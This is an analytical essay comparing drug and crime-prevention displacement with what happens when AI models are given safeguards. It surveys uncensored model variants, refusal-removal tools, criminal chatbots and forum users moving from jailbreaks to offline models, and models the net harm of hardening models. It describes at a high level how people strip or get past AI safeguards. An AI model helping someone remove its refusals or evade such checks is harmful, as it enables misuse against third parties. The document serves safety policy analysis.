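Purdue's Canadian company replaced OxyContin with a crush-resistant version, OxyNEO, in early 2012. Most provinces restricted public payment for the new pill at about the same time. Canadian studies therefore measure the combined effect of the crush-resistant pill and a smaller supply, and can't separate the two.

The two measures together reduced use of the drug. *Trends and uptake of new formulations of controlled‐release oxycodone in Canada* found that pharmacies dispensed 44.6% less slow-release oxycodone in April 2016 than in February 2012. In Ontario, doctors turned to hydromorphone, another strong opioid, which public plans still covered with fewer restrictions. Gomes and Juurlink (2019) report in *Understanding the Implications of a Shifting Opioid Landscape in Ontario* that after 2012 deaths involving oxycodone fell, deaths involving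 hydromorphone rose, and the province's overall rate of fatal opioid overdoses did not change.

Coroners' figures for the first year show the same substitution. According to Global News' *New coroner's numbers say Ontario opioid deaths are up*, hydromorphone deaths rose from 42 in 2011 to 64 in 2012, and total opioid deaths rose from 547 to 576, which the coroner later revised to 582. Global News also reports that Purdue made a slow-release hydromorphone pill, so the same company sold both the safeguarded drug and one of its substitutes.

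Hydromorphone may also have increased heart valve infections among people who inject drugs. *Recent hydromorphone injection and risk of incident infective endocarditis* cites some evidence that these life-threatening infections became more common in Ontario as hydromorphone prescriptions increased. These are correlations, but they resemble what happened after Opana ER was reformulated, when some people who misused it switched to a more dangerous way of taking it.

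Between 2015 and 2017, heroin deaths in Ontario rose from 88 to 189 and fentanyl deaths from 218 to 805. Gomes and Juurlink argue that limits on prescribing can push people towards a more dangerous illegal supply. But this rise began three years after the switch to OxyNEO, and Ontario added other restrictions on opioids in 2016 and 2017, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of OxyNEO itself.

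In *Shifts in substance use patterns among a cohort of people*, Karamouzian, Buxton and colleagues studied people who used opioids in British Columbia before and after the province stopped covering OxyContin. They found no reduction in the use of unregulated opioids, according to DB Recovery Resources' summary, *Canada*.

Canada also allowed generic copies of the old, crushable OxyContin, which the American FDA had blocked. Six companies began making them after Purdue's patent expired, according to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues, 2025). Health Canada proposed requiring crush resistance in 2015, but a new government dropped the plan the following year. By April 2016, the copies made up 55% of slow-release oxycodone pills dispensed in Quebec and less than 30% in every other province. They seemed to have little effect on the total amount of slow-release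 oxycodone dispensed nationally, probably because most public plans refused to pay for them. Although this nearly identical substitute was legal nationwide, the drug that gained in Ontario was a different one that patients could get more cheaply.

### When prevention spreads instead

Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer than drug researchers have, and they often find the opposite, which they call diffusion of benefits: a measure aimed at one place also reduces crime in nearby places it didn't target. If police patrols prevent 100 crimes on one street and 20 on the next, a study of the first street alone would underestimate the total benefit of 120. Diffusion probably happens partly because offenders don't know exactly where the patrols end, so they avoid the whole neighbourhood.

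The best evidence comes from systematic reviews for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that pools studies of social policy. One of these, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), covers 65 studies of policing that concentrates officers on small areas with a lot of crime. Of the 78 tests in those studies, 62 found noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small but statistically significant, and smaller in randomised trials than in other studies. Where researchers also measured the surrounding areas, the reductions were more likely to spread to them (diffusion) than to push crime into them (displacement).

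Two other Campbell reviews also found little evidence of displacement. Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues (2020) pooled 34 studies of problem-oriented policing, in which police look for the cause of a recurring problem, such as a badly lit car park, and try to fix it. Crime and disorder fell by about 34% relative to comparison areas or groups. The review found no significant displacement and some evidence that the benefits spread beyond the original targets. Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2019) reviewed 24 evaluations of focused deterrence, in which police warn particular gangs or repeat offenders that further violence will bring a swift response, and social services offer them help. Crime fell moderately on average, though none of the evaluations was a randomised trial. Few measured displacement, and those that did found little sign of it. In Boston, shootings also fell among untargeted gangs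 with ties to the targeted ones.

There are exceptions. Braga and colleagues mention newer hot-spot studies, including a large experiment in Bogotá, that found no effect, an increase in crime or modest displacement.

These reviews are a weaker guide to safeguards on products, because the studies mostly looked for crime that had moved a few streets away. If a burglar switched to online fraud, they would count that as a burglary prevented. Someone refused by an AI model can try a different model, which is a change of method or product rather than location. Police patrols also threaten offenders with arrest, which may make them cautious in nearby streets too, while a pill that is hard to crush doesn't carry that threat.

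Guerette and Bowers (2009) offer a closer comparison because they counted shifts in target, time and method as well as place. They reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder to commit by changing places or products. Of 574 checks, 26% found displacement and 27% found diffusion, meaning that crime also fell beyond what the measures targeted. In the few studies where the overall effect could be calculated, displaced crime tended to be less than the crime prevented.

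### The removal of carbon monoxide from British gas

The strongest evidence that blocking a method of suicide can save lives comes from changes to Britain's household gas. In the 1950s, suppliers made most of it from coal, and it contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. During the 1960s they moved to cleaner manufacturing processes and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. They did this mainly to save money, not in response to the suicide rate.

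Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while rates in most other European countries were rising. Gas accounted for more than 40% of the deaths in 1963, roughly 2,350 people, and for almost none by 1975.

These figures allow a rough estimate of displacement. Deaths from gas fell by about 2,350 a year and total deaths fell by 2,021, so deaths from other causes of suicide rose by about 330. If all of that rise came from people who would otherwise have used gas, then

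share replaced = 330 / 2,350 ≈ 14%

The true share may be lower, because suicides by other methods might have risen anyway, as they did elsewhere in Europe. It could also be higher if better treatment or a happier population was reducing suicide at the same time, hiding some of the switching.

*The Coal Gas Story* (Kreitman, 1976) examines suicides in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. In both places, suicides by gas fell among men and women of every age group as carbon monoxide disappeared from the gas supply. Suicides by other methods rose in some groups. A general improvement in mental health or psychiatric care can't easily explain this pattern, because it should have reduced suicides by every method. Some people evidently did turn to another method, but far too few to offset the fall in gas suicides.

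Clarke and Mayhew's explanation is that the alternatives required more preparation or put people off in other ways, and that many suicidal crises pass. People who got through the worst hours often did not try again.

### What keeps displacement small

The availability of a close substitute seems to matter most. Nothing else in a British home had been as easy to get at as gas, whereas patients in Ontario could get hydromorphone on a public plan. The reformulated OxyContin did more good in US states where heroin had been scarce. A substitute also has to be close for the person concerned. Crushable generics were legal throughout Canada but gained a large market share only in Quebec.

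The Australian interviews suggest that effort can deter people even when they know how to get past a safeguard. This deterrent may weaken as people get faster at bypassing the safeguard, and it also depends on how much they want the product. NOMAD's participants had other opioids available and used OxyContin only occasionally, so a little extra effort deterred most of them.

How long the motive lasts probably explains much of the difference between gas and opioids. A suicidal crisis may last for hours, and a delay can outlast it. Opioid dependence persists, which gives people time to find a dealer, learn a new method or persuade a doctor to prescribe something else. A safeguard that delays people for a week could stop someone who is acting on impulse but make almost no difference to someone with a lasting need.

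No study has varied the availability of substitutes and the persistence of the motive one at a time. With British gas, there were few close substitutes and the motive was often brief, while with OxyContin in the United States, substitutes were plentiful and the motive was addiction. Because both conditions differed between the cases, they can't show how much each one matters alone. They are least informative about mixed cases, such as a determined person with no good substitute or a casual one with many.

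## Where do people who misuse AI go when a model is guarded?

People who misuse AI seem to go wherever is most convenient. That may be an older version of the same model, an uncensored variant, another company's chatbot or a tool that involves no AI. Nobody knows how many take each route. No published study seems to have measured displacement after the release of a tamper-resistant model, as economists did for heroin deaths after Purdue reformulated OxyContin. The nearest work, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), models misusers' switching mathematically but doesn't measure it.

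Researchers have counted models, downloads and forum posts. These counts show which models people misuse now, but rarely what they did after they could no longer misuse another model.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022

Two image generators capable of nearly photorealistic pictures came out four months apart in 2022, one with strong safeguards and one with weak ones. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces what people did with each. OpenAI released the first, DALL-E 2, in April and kept its weights private. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, screened the finished pictures and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people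 without their consent.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022. Its training data contained a lot of pornography and some child sexual abuse material, and users could switch off its safety filter. At first, people who misused it mostly made fake images of celebrities. Within months, volunteers had written software that made it easy to depict private individuals, and others had built websites that let people with no technical skill do the same. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found that 34 such services had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. The main US hotline for child sexual exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though some concerned text, such as guides to grooming.

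The misuse of Stable Diffusion looks like displacement from a guarded model to an open one, but nobody recorded how many people had tried DALL-E 2 first. Stable Diffusion was also free, private and easy to modify, so it would have attracted many people even if DALL-E 2 had had no safeguards. Before 2022, making a convincing fake took time and skill with Photoshop or early AI tools. Many of the new users had probably never made one, so Stable Diffusion gave them a new opportunity instead of replacing a tool they already used.

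### Users who stayed with the old version

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering adult images out of the training data. This is probably the closest AI has come to the OxyContin switch. The big difference is that Purdue stopped shipping the old pill, whereas Stability AI could not recall version 1, so anyone who disliked the new version could keep using the old one.

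Many users abandoned version 2.0. One Reddit user wrote that this was "because it can not generate any NSFW content" (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual). To check such remarks, Kamachee and colleagues searched CivitAI, a popular site for sharing image and video models.

| On CivitAI | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for sexual images | At least 179,345 | 128 | About 1,400 |
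| Modified models for sexual content | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Sexual models for each non-sexual model | 0.49 | 0.20 | About 2.5 |

Kamachee and colleagues treat this as a success for data filtering, and the filter does seem to have made version 2 much less useful for sexual content. But the last row suggests that most of the difference has another source. Dividing the number of sexual models by the ratio gives the number of non-sexual ones:

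37,075 / 0.49 ≈ 76,000 for version 1

186 / 0.20 = 930 for version 2

Version 1 therefore also had about 81 times as many non-sexual models. People hardly used version 2 for anything, and only the remaining factor of 2.5 reflects a smaller share of sexual models among its derivatives. The filter may have caused some of version 2's general unpopularity, but users also complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists.

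The filter probably prevented little harm at the time, because people who wanted sexual images already had a model that could make them. If Stability AI had filtered the data for version 1, those people would have had to add the ability themselves, wait for another company's model or go without. We can't tell from the CivitAI figures which they would have chosen.

### One popular family of video models

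By 2025, AI video had reached a similar stage, and Kamachee and colleagues looked into which models people were using to make sexual videos. They chose ten families of open-weight video generators with more than 10,000 downloads a month. They searched for each name in three general and three sexual Reddit communities, on CivitAI, and on a site that archives CivitAI's models. The table gives the results for Wan 2.x, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

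| Wan 2.x's share of search hits | Non-sexual content | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 16% | 40% |
| Models on CivitAI and the archive | 41% | 62% |
| Videos on CivitAI | 91% | 94% |

In the sexual Reddit communities, Stable Video Diffusion, not Wan, came first, with 46% of hits. Two model families accounted for about 86% of hits there, so use was still highly concentrated.

Kamachee and colleagues wanted to know which models people use to make sexual videos of real people without their consent. Searching for such videos would have been legally and ethically risky, so they used sexual content in general as a proxy. Some of that content shows fictional characters or consenting adults, and some is cartoons. They acknowledge the problem with cartoons, but say none of the ten model families seemed to specialise in them. Search hits are also a rough measure of use, since one enthusiast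 can post hundreds of times and a short search term such as "Wan" can match unrelated posts.

Even a perfect count would show only which model people prefer when they can choose freely. On CivitAI, Wan accounted for almost as large a share of ordinary videos as of sexual ones, so most people probably picked it because it was good and easy to use. If Alibaba had made it resistant to sexual use, people making sexual videos might have switched to the next most popular family and lost very little, or many might have given up. The shares are consistent with either outcome. Similarly, no one could have predicted from OxyContin's popularity among misusers in 2009 how many would later turn to heroin or Opana ER.

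Alibaba reported filtering all of Wan's training data for sexual content but didn't explain how. Either the filter was weak or users later added the ability to generate it. CivitAI hosts thousands of small add-ons for that purpose.

Closed models attract the same kind of misuse as open ones when their safeguards are loose. Grok Imagine, a closed video generator whose owner, xAI, deliberately allowed sexual content, accounted for 12.7% of the discussion in the sexual Reddit communities. In late December 2025, people began using Grok's image editor to make sexual images of real people without their consent. At the peak, the editor produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. Users did not have to download weights or remove safeguards, which suggests that many misusers care more about convenience than about whether a model is open.

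### How many uncensored text models are there?

People who use language models leave fewer public traces than people who use image generators, because they rarely post the answers they get. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the supply of models, especially on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by Michigan Public, found more than 6,000 models there in spring 2026 whose makers had used refusal suppression, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) counted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July 2026.

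Three research teams made larger surveys of uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for telltale keywords. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from known uncensored models and traced others through shared ancestors and training data. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, separated original variants from compressed copies that run on ordinary computers.

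| Survey | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Collections of model files with telltale keywords, up to September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without effective safeguards | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Original uncensored variants, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of uncensored variants | 8,164 |

The totals differ partly because the studies use different definitions. Lin and colleagues included base models that never had any safety training, among them the most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads. Many honest developers presumably use it as a starting point for their own work. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which would pick up models made for interactive fiction.

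10a Labs identified at least 1,055 makers, 61% of whom had published only one variant. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. After a tool that automatically removes refusals appeared in late 2025, output rose from about 89 original variants a month to 338. Around two-fifths of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models of this size can run on a laptop but are far less capable than the best open-weight models.

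Sokhansanj gave unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 ordinary ones. On average, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the ordinary ones with 18.8%. A person who switches to a modified model at random may still get some refusals or garbled answers.

People who make uncensored models seem ready to work with whatever models are available. The share of new uncensored models based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide use, not to a preference for Chinese models. If one developer made its models hard to alter, most makers could probably switch to another developer's models within weeks.

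### Who uses the uncensored variants?

People had downloaded the models in Sokhansanj's survey 43.1 million times by September 2025, and the 20 most popular accounts supplied about 86% of that total. By comparison, a single popular Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. One person may download the same model several times, and a rented computer may download a new copy each time it starts. But thousands of people can also use a website that runs on one downloaded copy. Hugging Face also had no figures for about a tenth of the models.

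The programs that people build on the variants give a better idea of what the variants are used for. 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. The company classed 25% of the programs as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on having no safeguards. An AI model sorted the programs, and nobody checked its accuracy. Two security professionals reviewed 229 programs for Lin and colleagues and judged 14 of them (6%) malicious, all for sexual role-play or stories. The two teams used different definitions and looked at different periods, so the true share of malicious programs is uncertain.

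Convenience again seems to matter more than supply. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up around the time free software for running models at home matured, before the automatic tool multiplied the number of variants.

Some people pay for access to uncensored models. *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (heise online, 2026) reports that a start-up now makes money from models that don't refuse requests, which helps security teams but also creates new risks of misuse. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran uncensored models, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users. About 71% of the websites also offered guarded or closed models, so customers could use both kinds. Misusers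 may also combine several models.

Evidence about individuals is mostly anecdotal, because neither the developer nor the hosting site can see what someone does with a model on their own computer. Michigan Public describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get round a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a tool for removing refusals. The exchange shows someone blocked by safeguards learning about a substitute, but it doesn't show whether they used it or how often this happens.

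### What is inside a criminal chatbot?

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Many appear to be existing models under a new name. According to Lin and colleagues, the sellers of WormGPT claimed it ran on GPT-J, an open model with only 6 billion parameters. An earlier study by some of the same researchers examined 212 malicious AI applications and identified eight underlying models.

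*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a 2024 forum post by people who said they had developed one of these chatbots. They complained that journalists had exaggerated the danger. They wrote that their product was just GPT-J without restrictions, and that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

The trade in these services also looks small. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. About 20 of the 32 promoted applications. In the others, experienced users explained how to build a free alternative at home. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) counted 109 mentions of criminal chatbots on Dread, a dark-web forum where people discuss fraud, though a mention may be only a question or a comment on the news.

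Sellers still expect to find customers among people whose jailbreaks fail. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the security company Sophos found a new subscription service that could generate malware. Subscribers don't have to find and run an uncensored model themselves, so the service's main attraction may be convenience rather than any special ability.

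### What forum users did when jailbreaks stopped working

Hughes and colleagues provide the best evidence of movement over time. They collected 97,895 forum threads about AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later added threads up to July 2026.

Many people in the early discussions were interested in criminal chatbots, but few reported success with them. From early 2024, users talked less about these services and more about jailbreaking mainstream models. That became frustrating by the end of the year, as working jailbreaks grew hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Some users reported that DeepSeek's model had lighter safeguards than American ones. Others began sharing jailbreaks for open models that run offline. These jailbreaks keep working because the model never changes, but the offline models were slower, needed a powerful computer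 and gave much worse results.

This is displacement, but it leaves the misuser worse off. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of claims about AI, conclude that safeguards do make it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime on a large scale. But these safeguards belong to closed models, whose owners, unlike the developers of published models, can block a jailbreak as soon as they discover it.

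Criminals often don't need a substitute because the model doesn't refuse them. In 2026, many forum users took up Anthropic's Claude for programming, as legitimate programmers did. They mostly asked for ordinary code that any business needs, legal or illegal. A tamper-resistant safeguard would not affect these requests, because there is no refusal to remove.

Forum posts are limited evidence because people who use AI successfully for crime may keep quiet about it, and organised gangs and government hackers don't usually discuss their work on these sites. Hughes and colleagues also followed topics rather than individuals. Like the studies of OxyContin and heroin deaths, their work can show one thing declining as another grows, but not that the same people switched.

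AI companies' threat reports can't show what share of offenders use closed models, because a company can see misuse of its own service but not where people go after it closes their accounts. The reports do show that some offenders use closed models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites one such report about people who used language models at every stage of applying for jobs under false identities. The paper also describes a man who used ChatGPT in his preparations before setting off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Police may hear about such cases more often than about cases involving offline models, because investigators can ask a company for its records of a conversation.

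### Search engines, manuals and ready-made tools

People who misuse AI can also do without it. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, beginners got much less from AI coding assistants than from ready-made scripts, which other criminals sell or give away. They could also learn from more experienced members, and many valued the company as much as the instruction. For these people, a refusal from an AI model is a minor inconvenience, since the older methods still work.

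Brown and colleagues found that internet searches and unguarded open-weight models are enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. They wanted harder questions for their own test, so they generated 4,800 candidates and kept 1,227 that stronger models could answer but well-guarded ones refused. They then removed the questions that two weaker, unguarded models could usually get right. This left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. By this measure, a misuser who is refused by a guarded model can usually get the same answer from a weaker, unguarded one. But these were multiple-choice questions, which are much easier than carrying out a long technical project.

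Some kinds of misuse are much harder without AI than others. A fraudster can copy an old phishing email in seconds, but someone who wants a realistic fake video of a classmate would struggle to make one by hand. Safeguards on image and video models may therefore displace less misuse to older methods than safeguards on text models do, if no unguarded image or video model is available.

### How far behind are the open models?

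A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the gap between the best open and closed models at less than a year and shrinking. Stokel-Walker reports that George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models". Kurtz has a commercial interest in the warning because CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, but his claim fits the trend.

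These comparisons describe the best open-weight models, which need expensive hardware. A person with an ordinary laptop would probably use a variant with 3 to 8 billion parameters and lose far more than a year of progress. They could pay to rent a larger computer or use a website that runs a bigger model, but they would then have to trust a company with their requests.

The gap also matters more in some fields than in others. A model from last year can write a scam email as convincing as one from the newest model. Michigan Public says the gap may matter in cybersecurity, because in spring 2026 the most advanced closed models were starting to write code that exploits software flaws, in addition to finding them. Defenders with access to those models might therefore have had an advantage over attackers with open ones.

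Several developers of leading open-weight models now compete closely, though there is no standard estimate of the gaps between their models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States. If only American or only Chinese developers adopted a safeguard, the other country's models would still be available without it.

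Even a short delay could be useful if defenders use the time well. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats this as a race between defenders putting protection in place and adversaries finding a substitute. In one example, defenders finish at a rate of 0.5 a year, or once every two years on average, and adversaries at a rate of 4 a year, or once every three months. The chance that defenders finish first, and within a year, is

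0.5 / (0.5 + 4) × (1 − e^−4.5) ≈ 0.11

where e is about 2.718. If adversaries took a year on average instead of three months, the same formula would give a chance of about 26%. These rates are only assumptions. Nobody has measured how long real misusers take to find another model after one refuses them, and for many the answer may be minutes.

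## When does hardening one model reduce total harm?

Hardening a model, or making its safeguards harder to remove, reduces total harm unless the people it blocks do at least as much harm by other means. When OxyContin was made crush-resistant, some users switched to heroin, which seems to have been deadly enough to cancel the benefit. That result is less likely with AI, because people blocked from misusing one model usually end up with another that is no better. The more likely failure is that hardening one model achieves little while similar models remain unguarded.

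### A formula for the net effect

Suppose that everyone who misuses a model does the same amount of harm. Let p be the share of misusers whom a new safeguard blocks, d the share of blocked misusers who move to a substitute, and r the harm each of them does there relative to before. People who break the safeguard or download an uncensored variant of the same model don't count as blocked. The safeguard removes a share p of the original harm, and p × d × r comes back through substitutes, so

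change in harm = −p(1 − dr)

The safeguard reduces total harm only if dr is below 1. The table shows what happens to 100 misusers who each did one unit of harm, when p is 0.6 and d is 0.8. The safeguard blocks 60 of them, of whom 12 give up and 48 move elsewhere.

| r | Harm from the 40 who carry on | Harm from the 48 who move | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 24 | 64 | −36% |
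| 1.25 | 40 | 60 | 100 | None |
| 1.5 | 40 | 72 | 112 | +12% |

The value of p affects the size of the change but not its direction. If dr is above 1, a stronger safeguard increases total harm more than a weaker one.

Since d can't exceed 1, harm can rise only if r is above 1. Heroin met that condition, with an average death rate about 3.3 times that of painkiller misuse. If a substitute is exactly as harmful as the original, the safeguard reduces harm only because some people give up. In the example, harm would fall by 12%.

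Substitutes for a hardened model also improve with time. If r is 0.5 when a developer releases the model and 1.0 a year later, the benefit shrinks from 36% to 12%. In the baseline of *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sophisticated adversaries who can't get a model find an adequate replacement at a rate of 0.95 a year, so 39% still lack one after a year and 15% after two. That rate is an assumption, but some decline in the benefit seems unavoidable while unguarded models keep improving.

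### Casual and determined misusers

Averages can mislead when some misusers are much more persistent than others. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of casual misusers, and half of those move to a substitute where they do 80% as much harm. Harm from casual misuse then falls by 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 54%. Suppose the same safeguard blocks only 30% of determined misusers, all of whom move to the substitute. If they do 90% as much harm there as before, harm from determined misuse falls by 3%. If they do 150% as much, it rises by 15%.

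The total effect depends on how much of the original harm came from each group.

| Share of harm from casual misusers | Change if determined movers do 90% as much harm | Change if they do 150% as much |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −48.9% | −47.1% |
| 50% | −28.5% | −19.5% |
| 10% | −8.1% | +8.1% |

The share of misusers a safeguard blocks can be a poor measure of its effect on total harm. If nine in ten misusers are casual but cause only a tenth of the harm, the safeguard blocks 84% of all misusers but raises or lowers total harm by only 8%.

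*Who Does Withholding Delay?* also separates opportunistic misusers from sophisticated ones. It assumes that the sophisticated ones can always remove a default safeguard, which tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent. The paper also includes a cost that the formula above leaves out, which is that safeguards can get in the way of honest users, including people who use the model to defend against attacks. In simplified form, if a safeguard reduces opportunistic misuse by a share δ and defensive work by a share f, then

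net gain = δ × harm from opportunistic misuse − f × harm that defenders would prevent

For example, suppose opportunistic misuse does 10 units of harm, defenders using the model would prevent 40, and δ is 0.6. If f is 0.1, the safeguard reduces total harm by 6 − 4 = 2 units. If f is 0.2, it increases total harm by 8 − 6 = 2 units. Methods such as TAR, which noticeably reduce a model's general ability, could plausibly cause losses of this size.

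Developers would also need to estimate how many people give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full the method that the MATS abstract outlines. The developer first estimates how likely a beginner is to succeed after a given amount of time, and how much time beginners will spend before quitting. A team of testers then measures how much time the safeguards add. From this the developer works out how much harm beginners would still do, and subtracts the harm they would do if the AI assistant did not exist.

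The subtraction accounts for substitutes, because people without the assistant can still use whatever else is available. But the method relies partly on experts' guesses about how persistent misusers are. Clymer and colleagues also designed it for closed assistants, whose developers can keep testing, ban accounts and fix weaknesses as they appear. The developer of an open-weight model has to get the estimate right before release.

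### When the substitute attracts new users

The argument so far assumes that a safeguard only drives the people it blocks to the substitute. But Alpert and colleagues note that restricting the supply of a drug can attract new suppliers. They cite research finding that controls on particular methamphetamine ingredients affected prices only briefly, because producers switched to ingredients the law did not cover. New suppliers may also reach people who never used the original product.

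Let m be the harm that these newcomers do for each misuser who moves, measured on the same scale as r. Then

change in harm = −p(1 − d(r + m))

With p at 0.6, d at 0.8 and r at 0.5, harm falls by 36% if there are no newcomers (m = 0), falls by 12% if m is 0.5, and rises if m is above 0.75. For OxyContin, m may have been large, since the growth of the illegal market apparently contributed to deaths among cocaine users.

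For AI, m should include only the growth that hardening causes. Displacement from hardened models can't explain much of the recent growth in uncensored variants, because most models' refusals were already easy to remove. An effective safeguard, however, could send paying customers to services that sell uncensored access, and those services could spend the money on advertising or better models.

Hardening the most popular image and video models could instead scatter the volunteers who make add-ons for them across several less popular models, which might leave newcomers with fewer easy-to-use tools.

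### How far does the opioid comparison hold?

Opioid dependence keeps demand high. Curiosity is a much weaker motive, and someone who asks a model for something forbidden just to see what happens may not bother to try another model. Profit is a more lasting motive, but a fraudster will stop using AI if it costs more than it earns. Commitment to a violent cause or obsession with a particular victim may last as long as an addiction. Judging by motive alone, d is probably lower for AI misuse than for opioids, except among some of the most dangerous people.

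But switching to another AI model is much easier than finding a heroin dealer and risking arrest. These two differences have opposite effects on d, so it could be higher or lower for AI than for opioids.

The clearest difference is in r, because heroin was deadlier than the pill it replaced, while a substitute model is often weaker than the original. An r above 1 is possible if a blocked misuser joins a criminal forum and learns more harmful methods there, but there is little reason to think this is typical. Heroin mostly kills the people who take it, so fear keeps some pill users from switching, whereas a more harmful AI substitute doesn't deter misusers because it mostly hurts other people.

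Unlike Purdue, which withdrew its old pill, developers can't withdraw model weights they have already released. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in their analysis of fake intimate images that people will keep misusing existing models even if future ones have robust safeguards. Hardening a new model therefore protects only against harms that older unguarded models can't be used to cause. This limits the benefit, but it also makes a sudden rise in harm less likely, because people already misusing an older model can keep using it.

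Finally, researchers discovered the shift to heroin because officials record deaths and usually the drugs involved, but most AI misuse leaves no such record. Tse and colleagues add that users can strip out any watermark or label built into an open-weight model, so investigators may be unable to tell that a fake video was made with AI, let alone which model made it. If hardening one video model sent its misusers to another, the number of fakes might stay the same without anyone knowing why. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence that open-weight models are safe, and the absence of visible displacement is equally weak evidence that misusers haven't switched models.

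The reformulation of OxyContin increased harm mainly because users switched to a much more dangerous drug. Hardening an AI model usually doesn't leave people with a much more dangerous substitute, so the OxyContin case doesn't give much reason to expect that hardening will increase harm. It is still a good reason to check what happens to substitutes before judging a safeguard successful.

### Marginal risk

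Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to what already exists. A safeguard can't prevent more harm than the marginal risk of releasing the model without it, unless it also affects the other tools people could use. Suppose people would do 100 units of harm with an unguarded model, but 60 units with other tools if the model didn't exist. The marginal risk of releasing it unguarded is 40 units. A perfect safeguard would send those people back to the other tools, so it would also prevent 40 units.

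Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing marginal risk in six steps: identify the threat and who might carry it out, establish how serious it is without open models, establish how well existing defences work, look for evidence that open models add to the threat, consider how easily society could defend against the added threat, and state uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models increase risk, not that the studies were wrong.

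"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" also applies its method for assessing marginal risk to two threats. Open models posed considerable marginal risk for fake intimate images, because people could adapt them to depict a particular person and then share the adapted models with others who had no technical skill. The marginal risk was low for automated detection of software flaws, because attackers already had other tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open one. That judgement dates from March 2024, and models have since become so much better at finding and exploiting flaws that the analysis would need to be repeated.

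Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues explain that they relied more on the comparison with existing models than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. Transformer objects that this standard is "a moving target", since every new release changes what the next one has to match.

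### When every developer points to the others

Suppose three companies publish equally capable models, 100 people misuse them, split evenly among the three, and no other substitute exists. Whenever a company hardens its model perfectly, 10% of that model's misusers give up and the rest spread evenly over any unhardened models. Hardening one model leaves about 97 misusers, hardening two leaves about 92, and hardening all three leaves none, because the misusers have no unhardened model to move to. While the other two do nothing, each company can truthfully argue that its own safeguard would prevent only about 3% of the misuse, but if all three leave their models unhardened for that reason, all 100 misusers remain.

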